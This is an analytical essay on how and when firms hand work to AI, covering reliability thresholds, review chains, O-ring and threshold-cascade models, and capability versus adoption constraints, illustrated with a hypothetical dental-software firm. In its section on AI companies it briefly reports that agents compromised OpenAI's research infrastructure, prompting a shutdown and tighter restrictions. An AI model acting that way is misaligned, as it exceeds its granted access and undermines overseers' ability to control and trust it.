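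A rising tide makes a sudden change less likely for any one task but more likely for a whole firm, because if length hardly matters, long and short tasks reach the same success rate at nearly the same time. If the trend in these ratings holds, AI reaches a given success rate on ten-hour tasks only about nine months after it does on one-hour tasks. Average acceptance rates across all kinds of work ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. Rates were closer together for the kinds of work a dental-software firm mostly does, from 56% for computing, management and finance to 64% for office support, a gap of about a year's progress. AI could therefore take a decade to become reliable, yet pass a 96% threshold on most of the dental-software firm's written tasks within a year or two.

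The firm's tasks would probably be more spread out than that. Some need higher reliability than others, as the payslips and adverts showed. Every task in the survey also came with all the information needed to do it, which may not be true of the firm's tasks.

A sudden handover of a task needn't produce a sudden gain in productivity. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a firm which keeps comparing costs switches from people to machines exactly when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

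### When checks leave the middle of a chain

Suppose closing the dental firm's monthly accounts takes ten steps, and AI does all ten before the bookkeeper checks the result. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, the firm needs an average of 2.9 attempts to get correct accounts. At 99% per step, it needs 1.1.

The bookkeeper could instead check each step as AI finishes it. The table uses assumed times of 10 minutes for each of these checks and an hour for checking the finished accounts.

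| What the bookkeeper checks | Checking time at 90% per step | Checking time at 99% per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 111 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Only the finished accounts | 172 minutes | 66 minutes |

The two methods take equally long when AI gets about 94.5% of steps right. If those are the only options, an improvement from 94% to 95% takes the bookkeeper out of the middle of the process altogether.

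A firm that can also check work partway through would remove its checks in stages. If the bookkeeper could check each half of the accounts in 35 minutes, the firm would still drop eight of its ten checks at once, when the agent's reliability reached about 91% per step. It would go from two checks to one at about 97%. These changes would be seven months apart at the pace METR measured for software, and three years apart at the pace in the worker ratings.

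The change is most abrupt when checking a step takes as long as doing it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) cites evidence that checking, debugging and correcting AI's work often takes longer than doing the task by hand. Suppose each of the ten steps takes 10 minutes to do and 10 minutes to check, and that checking a run of several steps also takes 10 minutes. Giving AI a single step never saves time, however reliable it is. But a run of three steps, checked once, saves time as soon as AI gets more than 69% of steps right. At that point the firm goes from using no AI to giving it nine of the ten steps, in three runs. Total human time is 100 minutes just before and just after the change, so someone looking only at the firm's costs would not see how much had changed.

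Demirer and colleagues call such levels reorganisation thresholds. Between thresholds, better AI saves the firm less and less, because it only improves steps that AI already does. At each threshold, the benefit of further improvement usually jumps because AI takes over a longer stretch of work.

In their model, a firm also can't find these thresholds by looking at one task at a time. In one example, AI does a three-step job with success rates of 95%, 30% and 90%. The first step takes a person 25 units of time to do and 25 to check, the middle step 6 and 3.5, and the last 8 and 4. Judged separately, only the last step is worth giving to AI, and the job takes 35.4 units of human time. Giving AI all three steps and checking only the end result takes 15.6. The firm does best to hand over the middle step even though AI gets it wrong 70% of the time, because keeping a person there would mean doing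 or checking the time-consuming first step separately.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each retry has an independent chance of success. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt. If an AI always fails the middle step for the same reason, no number of retries will finish the job. The end check must also catch every error, which is harder for accounts than for software with good automatic tests.

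Some evidence supports the part of the model about neighbouring steps. Demirer and colleagues found that when similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the step in the workflow where it also does the steps on either side. AI also does a smaller share of the work in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered. But these data are snapshots, so they don't show whether firms reorganise suddenly.

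### What the last human steps hold back

If AI's part of the work takes almost no time, a firm with the same staff can increase its output only until they are fully busy with the part that remains:

maximum increase in output = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

Automating 90% of the work raises output at most tenfold, and automating 99% raises it at most a hundredfold. If the dental firm's engineers finish ten features a year, they could finish up to 100 with 90% automation and up to 1,000 with 99%. Nine tenths of the possible gain comes from automating the last few human steps, so a firm that wants to grow has more reason to automate each step than the one before.

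A firm that only wants to cut costs gains far less from the last steps of automation. If its output stays the same, automating the first 90% of the work saves 90% of the wage bill, and automating the next 9% saves another 9%. The dental firm has 1,000 client practices and probably couldn't find 100,000, and its existing clients might not even want 1,000 new features a year.

So whether the last steps matter this much depends on demand. In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas makes the same argument about jobs. If AI does nine of a job's ten tasks, the firm may hire more people for the tenth, but only if lower prices increase sales enough. People may want much more software as it gets cheaper, but they won't buy much more insulin than they need. A dental-software firm is somewhere in between, because each practice needs only one booking system.

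Learning on the job is another reason the later steps matter more. The economist Phil Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), gives the example of debugging code that someone else wrote. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing a feature and four hours debugging it. If AI writes the code, the engineer understands it less well, and debugging might take eight hours. Automating the writing alone would then save no time, but automating the debugging too would save all eight hours.

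Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* extends this to groups of related tasks. When AI can do only a few of the tasks, it has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of those by hand to stay good at the rest. Once AI can do the rest too, the firm has no reason to keep people doing any of them. AI might produce disappointing results in a department for years and then replace the whole department.

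### Why the remaining human work can gain value

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up because one of its rubber seals, an O-ring, failed in cold weather. The accident gave its name to an economic model of work in which one bad step can ruin everything. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, wrote expected output as:

E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

There are *n* tasks, and each *q* is the average share of the product's full value that remains after someone does that task. *B* is the output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. The first term shows how output grows with the amount of capital *k*.

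Because the model multiplies the qualities together, small differences in skill cause large differences in output. Ten workers who each preserve 95% of the value together produce 60% of the maximum, while ten who each preserve 99% produce 90%. A firm can't make up for poor work with more of it, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Kremer used the model to help explain the income gap between rich and poor countries, but it also applies to a firm that uses both people and AI.

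In the model, firms do better to keep people early on. Suppose the dental firm's staff do all ten tasks of a project at 99% quality, and AI could do nine of them at 95%. Using AI for those nine would lower the project's expected value from 90% of the maximum to 62%. If a successful project is worth much more than the staff's wages, the firm should refuse AI even if it is free.

When AI becomes good enough, the tasks left to people can become more valuable. If the other nine tasks improve from 90% to 99% quality, any improvement in the tenth is worth 2.4 times as much as before. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor making the same point about the human links in a production chain.

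Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people have a fixed amount of time, so they can concentrate on whatever tasks machines leave them. If an employee spends two hours a day on each of four tasks and AI takes over three, the employee can spend all eight hours on the fourth and will probably do it better. To take over that task as well, AI must match the work the employee does with eight hours a day rather than two. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, as wages do at first in Kulveit and colleagues' model.

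They also find that a firm may have to adopt AI for several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly. Focus can therefore delay the handover of the last human task, but the other tasks may still pass to AI together rather than gradually.

Once AI is better than people at most of the tasks, the people who remain can lower the value of the whole project, because the scores for each task are multiplied together. With AI at 99.9% on nine tasks and a person at 95% on the tenth, the project reaches 94% of its maximum value, compared with 99% if AI does everything. Trammell made this point in the interview with Patel, adding that people might also slow the work down. A skilled person in the last job can therefore go from being an advantage to being a disadvantage even if their work gets no worse.

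In Kremer's version for work done in sequence, the best workers do the final stages, because a mistake there wastes everything that came before. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and he painted the face and hands. This suggests that the last person left at a firm would work at the end of the sequence. At the dental firm, that person might be the engineer who approves each release. A firm that checks only the end of a chain would put its checker in the same place.

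The model therefore predicts that the handover will come late and finish quickly. That prediction is weaker for work where mistakes do limited damage. A dull advert doesn't disrupt the firm's schedule, so the firm can give adverts to AI without waiting to hand over other work.

### How widely thresholds differ between firms

If 1,000 firms each reorganise overnight but on different dates, the industry changes gradually. The pace depends on how widely their thresholds differ and how fast AI improves.

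As an illustration, suppose each firm needs a particular time horizon before it hands over engineering, and the required horizons follow a lognormal distribution. This means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve, so the spread can be measured in doublings. A standard deviation of one doubling puts about two thirds of firms between half and twice the median. A standard deviation of three puts the same share between an eighth of the median and eight times it. The time in which AI's horizon passes the requirements of the middle 80% of firms is:

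months from 10% to 90% of firms = 2.56 × standard deviation in doublings × months per doubling

| Standard deviation | Doublings from 10% to 90% of firms | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 doubling | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 doublings | 7.7 | 28 | 54 |
| 5 doublings | 12.8 | 46 | 90 |

At the faster pace, the share of firms crossing their thresholds would peak at about 4% a month if the deviation were three doublings, and about 11% if it were one. Most people in the industry would probably call 11% a month sudden.

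Nobody has measured how widely these thresholds vary among real firms. Dental-software firms have similar products, use the same few AI models and face the same privacy laws, which should keep their thresholds close together. A supplier could bring them closer still by selling all of them a ready-made agent for dental support. But some firms rely on one employee's memory instead of written rules, and some have calendar software so tangled that it would take 500 hours to rebuild in separate parts. Reorganising the work can cut the longest task to a fifth of its length, so this alone could put two firms' thresholds 2.3 doublings of task length apart.

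A local telephone exchange, for example, could change from human operators to automatic equipment in one night. But as Imas told Patel, replacing the operators took 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, even though the technology already existed. Automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets at first, and it spread as the equipment improved.

### When one firm's move brings on the next

A firm's threshold can also change when a rival makes its decision. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person.

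In a hypothetical industry of 100 dental-software firms, the boldest hands support over to AI whatever the others do, the next does so once one firm has moved, the next once two have moved, and so on until all 100 have moved. If the second firm instead waits for two others, the boldest firm moves and nobody follows. The two industries are almost identical on average, but in one every firm hands support over to AI, while the other stalls at 1%. Granovetter's best-known example is the same, with rioters in place of firms.

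Real industries are probably less fragile. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) confirms that tiny differences in a group can stop a cascade, but finds that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome more predictable. If one firm in the stalled industry tries AI early, perhaps because its support manager quits, the cascade starts again. A stall is therefore more likely to be temporary than permanent, unless the early firms do badly and discourage the others.

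AI's progress and competition can be combined in one equation. Suppose required horizons have a standard deviation of σ doublings, and a firm's requirement is *k* doublings lower when all its rivals have moved than when none have. If AI's horizon is *x* doublings above the original median requirement, the share of firms that have moved, *F*, satisfies:

F = Φ((x + k × F) ÷ σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. This illustration adds AI progress to Granovetter's idea and isn't his own model.

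The share can jump only if *k* is more than about 2.5 times σ. This means competition must lower a firm's requirement by about the gap between the boldest tenth of firms and the most cautious tenth. If the standard deviation is one doubling, competition must cut the requirement to less than about a sixth of its original level. If it is three doublings, the requirement must fall to less than about a 180th, which seems impossible.

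With σ at 1 and *k* at 3, adoption rises gradually to 27% of firms and then jumps to 90% with no further improvement in AI. The jump comes while AI's horizon is still well below what the median firm originally required. Competition too weak to cause a jump still speeds up the change. With σ at 1 and *k* at 2, going from 10% to 90% of firms takes three to four months at the faster pace, instead of nine. With σ at 3 and the same *k*, it takes 22 months instead of 28.

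Competition can lower some requirements much more than others. A firm losing clients to a cheaper rival might accept support answers that it would once have rejected. But a price war doesn't make an agent capable of rebuilding a calendar, so a cascade is more plausible in support than in engineering. If clients are slow to switch, the pressure also builds slowly.

Cascades can also start without any cost advantage. Imas worries that firms will lay people off to show they are keeping up with AI, and that other firms will follow even if the layoffs leave them worse off. Imas saw no real evidence of mass white-collar layoffs at the time of the interview. If such a cascade happened, firms would probably reverse some of the layoffs because they would still need the work done.

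A firm's threshold can also rise when its rivals switch to AI. Imas argues that people will pay extra for some services because a person provides them. If every other dental-software firm used AI for support, the last one with human phone support might attract dental practices that dislike chatbots. For firms like that one, *k* would be negative, and the industry could settle into a mix of AI-run and human-run support.

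### From a task to an economy

| Level | Conditions for an abrupt change | Conditions for a gradual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | One bar settles the decision, and the firm can easily tell when AI clears it | The firm reduces its review step by step as success rises |
| Firm | Checking costs nearly as much as doing, and AI can do long unbroken runs of steps | Steps that need people are scattered through the work, or mistakes do little damage |
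| Industry | Thresholds mostly lie within a factor of two of the median, or rivals' moves lower them by more than their spread | Thresholds differ by factors of ten or more, and clients are slow to change supplier |
| Economy | Most industries have similar thresholds, or AI progress accelerates sharply | Fields differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and each needs the others' output |

An abrupt change is more plausible within one firm than across an economy. METR expects AI's time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work. If they vary by a factor of 1,000 across the middle 80% of the economy's work, AI would need about ten doublings to cover that range, which would take three years at 3.6 months per doubling or almost six years at seven months. If AI doubled its own rate of progress, the three years would become 18 months. These figures assume that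 capability is the only limit. If firms delay integration for years, they could later change faster than AI is improving.

Three years would be fast by historical standards, but even a fast handover might raise total output slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the American economy, the tasks that people still do limit the value of what machines do well. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, yet output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

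Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly past automation spread. They also fitted the model to decades in which machines took over tasks far more slowly than the 3.6-month doubling time would imply. If the faster pace extends to work outside software, the model could badly underestimate growth. Even then, the limit would remain for as long as some essential tasks need people. The dental firm, for example, even with no employees, could sell only as much booking software as human dentists can use.

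## Whether capability or adoption is the binding constraint

The founder of the dental-software firm can work out whether adoption or capability is holding back a handover by imagining two changes. In the first, AI stays as it is and every obstacle to using it disappears. The agent can open all the systems it needs, someone has written down the rules that only staff know, and managers are willing to rely on the results. If only this change would bring the handover forward, adoption is the binding constraint. In the second, the firm stays as it is and AI improves. If only that would bring the handover forward, the binding constraint is capability.

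A firm can try a small version of this. Suppose the dental firm has two models answer 200 old support tickets, once with their current access and once with access to the billing system and written refund rules as well. Based on the earlier figures for support, the firm needs at least 87% of answers to be right. The results below are invented.

| Model | Correct with current access | Correct with full access and written rules |
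| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's model | 70% | 88% |
| Newest model | 76% | 95% |

With the firm's current set-up, a year of AI progress adds six percentage points, which isn't enough to reach the threshold. Better access takes even last year's model over it, so adoption is the binding constraint and has been for a year. If full access had brought the older model to 80% and the newest to 90%, the firm would have needed both full access and the newest model.

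The same idea works with dates. The capability date is when AI would be good enough if the firm were ready for it, and the adoption date is when the firm would be ready if AI were good enough:

handover date = the later of the capability date and the adoption date

If AI was good enough for support in January 2026 but the firm won't be ready until September 2027, support passes to AI in September 2027, and better AI in 2025 would not have changed that date.

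If a firm starts preparing only after AI has proved capable of running it, and preparation takes a year, the handover comes a year later. Saving a month on either AI development or preparation would bring the handover forward by a month, so capability and adoption are both binding constraints.

### Support, engineering and management

For support, the next stage is to delegate the whole function and have staff review samples. If support is as easy for AI as software, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would get between 0.4% and 3.2% of 15-minute tickets wrong, depending on which of the earlier curves is right. The firm can accept 13%. The more likely obstacle is that the agent has no access to the billing system and no record of the founder's rule that old clients get two months' grace on late payments. A better model would also lack that rule, although it might infer it from past tickets if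 it had access to them.

In engineering, removing every obstacle to adoption would let agents take on more of the fault-fixing immediately, but rebuilding the calendar would still be too long a task for them. Capability is therefore the binding constraint on the rebuild. The firm can lower the capability it needs by dividing the project into smaller pieces, which would cut the wait for a long enough task horizon from about 13 months to five.

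METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment close to the second half of the test. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so it was 1.8 times as fast. The people and the task were comparable, so the better model probably caused the difference.

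This was a pilot on one self-contained task, with few obstacles to using AI. The gain could be much smaller in a firm where code waits for review. If the dental firm wrote code 1.8 times as fast, its ten-day feature would still take 7.3 days, because review and release would still take four.

In management, capability looks like the binding constraint. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' newest trial lost money, even though the agents could choose what to sell. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a more encouraging test. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of its owner's time. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201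 cities and counties to produce the first issues.

Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if MBA students had written it, but he stopped before the launch, so he never learned whether the model could run the business. He guessed that it would need a few hours of human work a week. At three hours a week, that is about 13 hours a month instead of 20 minutes. A human board member could supply those hours, so an AI might be able to manage a firm well before the firm can operate without human help.

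### Why AI companies still need people

AI companies face the fewest obstacles to adopting agents. Their researchers understand agents, they have the newest models, and their managers want to automate the work. Yet OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. By then, its agents were running for several times as many hours as its researchers worked, but high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. If adoption were the main constraint, agents would probably be doing more of the planning there.

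One explanation is that people keep these decisions because they want to, whether or not AI could make them well. OpenAI says its plans must depend on preserving human control. Cases where people let AI try are therefore more informative. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes CRUX, a project that had agents carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers "unambiguously". METR's staff likewise considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

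There is also reason to expect this weakness to last. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and that it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. The dental firm's founder might wait a year to find out whether a price rise was a mistake, which makes pricing a poor source of training data.

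AI companies do have some adoption problems, though. In August, OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher used about 12 times as much computing on agents as the median researcher. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) takes this to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them hesitantly. By October, the median had quadrupled, but the gap was still almost tenfold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These researchers had access to much the same AI, so capability alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

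However, their jobs also differ. OpenAI counts project managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. Someone who spends 12 times as much on agents also may not get 12 times as much done. OpenAI found that agent use was growing faster among researchers than in its other teams. Research may suit agents better, or researchers may have had more practice with them.

A lack of trust can hold back adoption even at a company that builds AI. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by "confidence in monitoring", according to Kahn. More capable models can be harder to monitor, so an improvement in AI could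 make full AI operation possible sooner but delay its adoption.

A company that can't use its best model may still be able to use another. In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. The dental firm could likewise run support on an older model if its clients distrusted the newest one.

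### Why firms might be slower than AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society, although their own project found a limit to what AI can do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the effects of even very good AI will depend on firms, professions and regulators, which change at their own speed.

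*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved a factory owner little. The large gains came after owners rearranged the building around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay for AI to be especially long where mistakes endanger people.

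Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may speed up drug discovery, but say clinical trials would still take years. They ask how trials could become faster, since people can work on removing an obstacle. The dental firm faces a similar delay on a smaller scale. Its agents might produce a new calendar feature overnight, but a busy practice may be willing to retrain its receptionists only twice a year, in which case the firm would have to wait even if it had no employees of its own.

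A new firm can avoid some of the delay because it has no staff to retrain and no old procedures to replace. This weakens any forecast that assumes existing firms must all reorganise first. But the trials of AI-run businesses suggest that new firms still face obstacles outside their control, such as websites that block automated users and official forms that require a human identity.

A further objection is that AI can do much of the reorganising. At the dental firm, an agent could interview the bookkeeper and write the missing manual in an afternoon, but it would have much more trouble persuading 1,000 practices to trust it with patient records. Kapoor and colleagues reject the stronger view that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles, and call it technological determinism.

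It is hard to tell from national productivity data whether capability or adoption is the binding constraint. Suppose software work makes up 3% of a country's working hours and AI doubles what each of those hours produces. The country could then produce the same output with 1.5% fewer hours, and if this happened over two years, productivity growth would rise by about three quarters of a percentage point a year. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy could hide that. Weak productivity growth would also fit either explanation, since AI that can't do most jobs and AI that most firms haven't learned to use would both have little effect on output.

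Comparing firms that use the same models would be more informative. If adoption is the constraint, firms that have reorganised should be far ahead of the rest. If capability is the constraint, even the keenest firms should get stuck at the same kind of work. Both patterns seem to exist. The AI companies are far ahead of the smaller businesses that Kellogg Insight places mostly at its lowest level of adoption, but even they are stuck on setting priorities and judging results.

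The autonomy that firms grant AI follows the same pattern. Even at OpenAI, people often step in during longer tasks, and in August none of the parts of its AI research that Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. A firm at Kellogg Insight's lowest level has hardly had to decide how much autonomy to give AI. So adoption probably explains why a typical small firm is behind OpenAI, while capability explains why OpenAI still has human researchers. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of adoption because AI research involves an unusual amount of coding, which AI does well.

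### A constraint that changes over time

The binding constraint on a task can also change within a year or two, as it seems to have done for some programmers. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower between February and June 2025, so getting more of them to use AI then would not have helped. METR began a second experiment that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR no longer trusted the experiment's results.

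METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. And wanting to use a tool doesn't prove that it saves time. But willingness to use AI was clearly no longer much of an obstacle for these developers, so further gains had to come from better AI or from changes elsewhere, such as faster code review. OpenAI expects a similar shift in research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' time and holding back progress as agents take over some of the other work.

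Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a change of this kind could cause a sudden jump in AI's economic value. *situational awareness summarized part 1* notes that in 2024 GPT-4o could search the web but couldn't use Excel. To get value from a model with such gaps, a firm had to build software and procedures around them. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *situational awareness*, expected developers to fill those gaps and produce a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a firm much as a remote employee does. It would have its own accounts, read the firm's documents, message colleagues and work on projects by itself.

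Firms already know how to take on remote employees, so they could start using this AI quickly. They might still be fitting the older, weaker models into their work when it arrived, in which case they would never get the full value of those models. From outside, AI would seem to have little economic effect for years and then a very large one. In symbols, with *L* for the months a firm needs to integrate a model and *G* for the months until the remote worker arrives, a firm skips the weaker model if:

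L(weaker model) > G + L(remote worker)

Suppose the dental firm needs 24 months to build a support system around a weaker model, but the AI remote worker arrives in 18 months and takes two months to set up. The remote worker is then ready four months before the custom system would be, and support goes from almost no AI to nearly all AI in month 20.

A firm might wait for an AI remote worker even if it could finish integrating a weaker model first. Suppose integration takes 12 months and costs $60,000, and the weaker model then saves $5,000 a month for eight months until the remote worker replaces it. The firm would save $40,000, which is less than it spent. If many firms made this calculation, adoption would jump when the remote worker arrived, even though firms could adopt AI faster than it improves. But some of the $60,000 would pay for things the remote worker also needs, such as written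 refund rules. If half of it did, the firm would be $10,000 better off starting now.

Coding hasn't followed Aschenbrenner's pattern so far, because programmers got a great deal of value from models well short of a remote worker, as Claude Code's fast-growing revenue suggests. At OpenAI, the median researcher used agents only modestly in January but every day by mid-August. The median researcher in its November survey would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep agents, EconoTimes reports. Coding needed little integration because programmers already kept their work in text files with automated tests, so weaker models could be useful before stronger ones replaced them.

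The argument may be stronger for the dental firm's support or accounts, where the rules and records are harder for an agent to reach. It is too early to tell, because the AI remote worker doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI's test set up each model much like a new employee, and none met the test's standard.

AI may also gradually become easier to integrate. OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If firms can use the intern with almost as little preparation as they would need for the researcher, they will get a good part of the value early, and the later jump will be smaller than Aschenbrenner expected.

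### How an overhang builds

When AI improves faster than firms adopt it, there is a capability overhang, meaning that people in firms still do work that available AI could do. Suppose AI needs 24 more months before it can handle the dental firm's sales, and the firm needs 18 months to get ready, so capability is the binding constraint. If AI improves twice as fast, it is ready after 12 months. Adoption is then the binding constraint, and the overhang lasts six months, until the firm is ready.

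Progress may already have sped up that much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. In the sales example, AI would be ready after 22 months at 1.1 times the old pace, so capability would still be the binding constraint. At 1.4 times, AI would be ready after 17 months, just before the firm would be.

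METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If that is right, capability dates will keep moving closer, and adoption will become the constraint on more kinds of work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's finding. The evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers. A doubling on such tasks could bring the date for engineering forward by many months but hardly affect the date for management.

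Part of the acceleration isn't available to ordinary firms yet. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. Those models add nothing to the dental firm's overhang until the companies release them. If a company released several improvements at once, the overhang could grow suddenly.

### Whether the overhang ends suddenly

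An overhang ends suddenly if many firms are waiting for the same thing. Imagine 1,000 small software firms whose AI is good enough to handle customer support, but whose insurers won't cover mistakes it makes with patient data. If one large insurer changes its policy, they could all hand support over to AI within a few months. A supplier that connects agents to a popular billing system could have the same effect, and so could an AI remote worker that firms could use without special preparation.

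If each firm has its own obstacles, the overhang shrinks slowly. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms needs a specialist to connect its systems and write down its rules, and there are enough specialists for 20 firms a month. The last firm is ready after 50 months, however good AI becomes. If agents gradually take over the specialists' work, so that the number of firms they can help each month doubles every six months, the last firm is ready after 19 months.

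AI keeps improving while firms wait, so a slow change across an industry can still be abrupt for each firm. A firm that hands customer support to AI in 2026 might keep staff to check every refund for a year or two. A firm that isn't ready until 2028 might skip that stage because AI is by then good enough to check the refunds too. Its support staff would see almost no change for two years and then lose most of their work at once.

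The overhang can also grow again after it starts to shrink. If an agent at one dental-software firm leaked thousands of patient records, practices might demand human support from every supplier, including those whose agents had made no serious mistakes. All of those firms would then have to rehire, even though AI's abilities had not changed.

The dental firm could judge which is more likely in its own case by listing the obstacles to AI support and estimating how many months each would take to remove. An insurer or supplier might remove some of them for every firm on the same day. But if the obstacle that takes longest to remove is a billing system that only one engineer understands, the firm will still be working on it after its rivals have moved.
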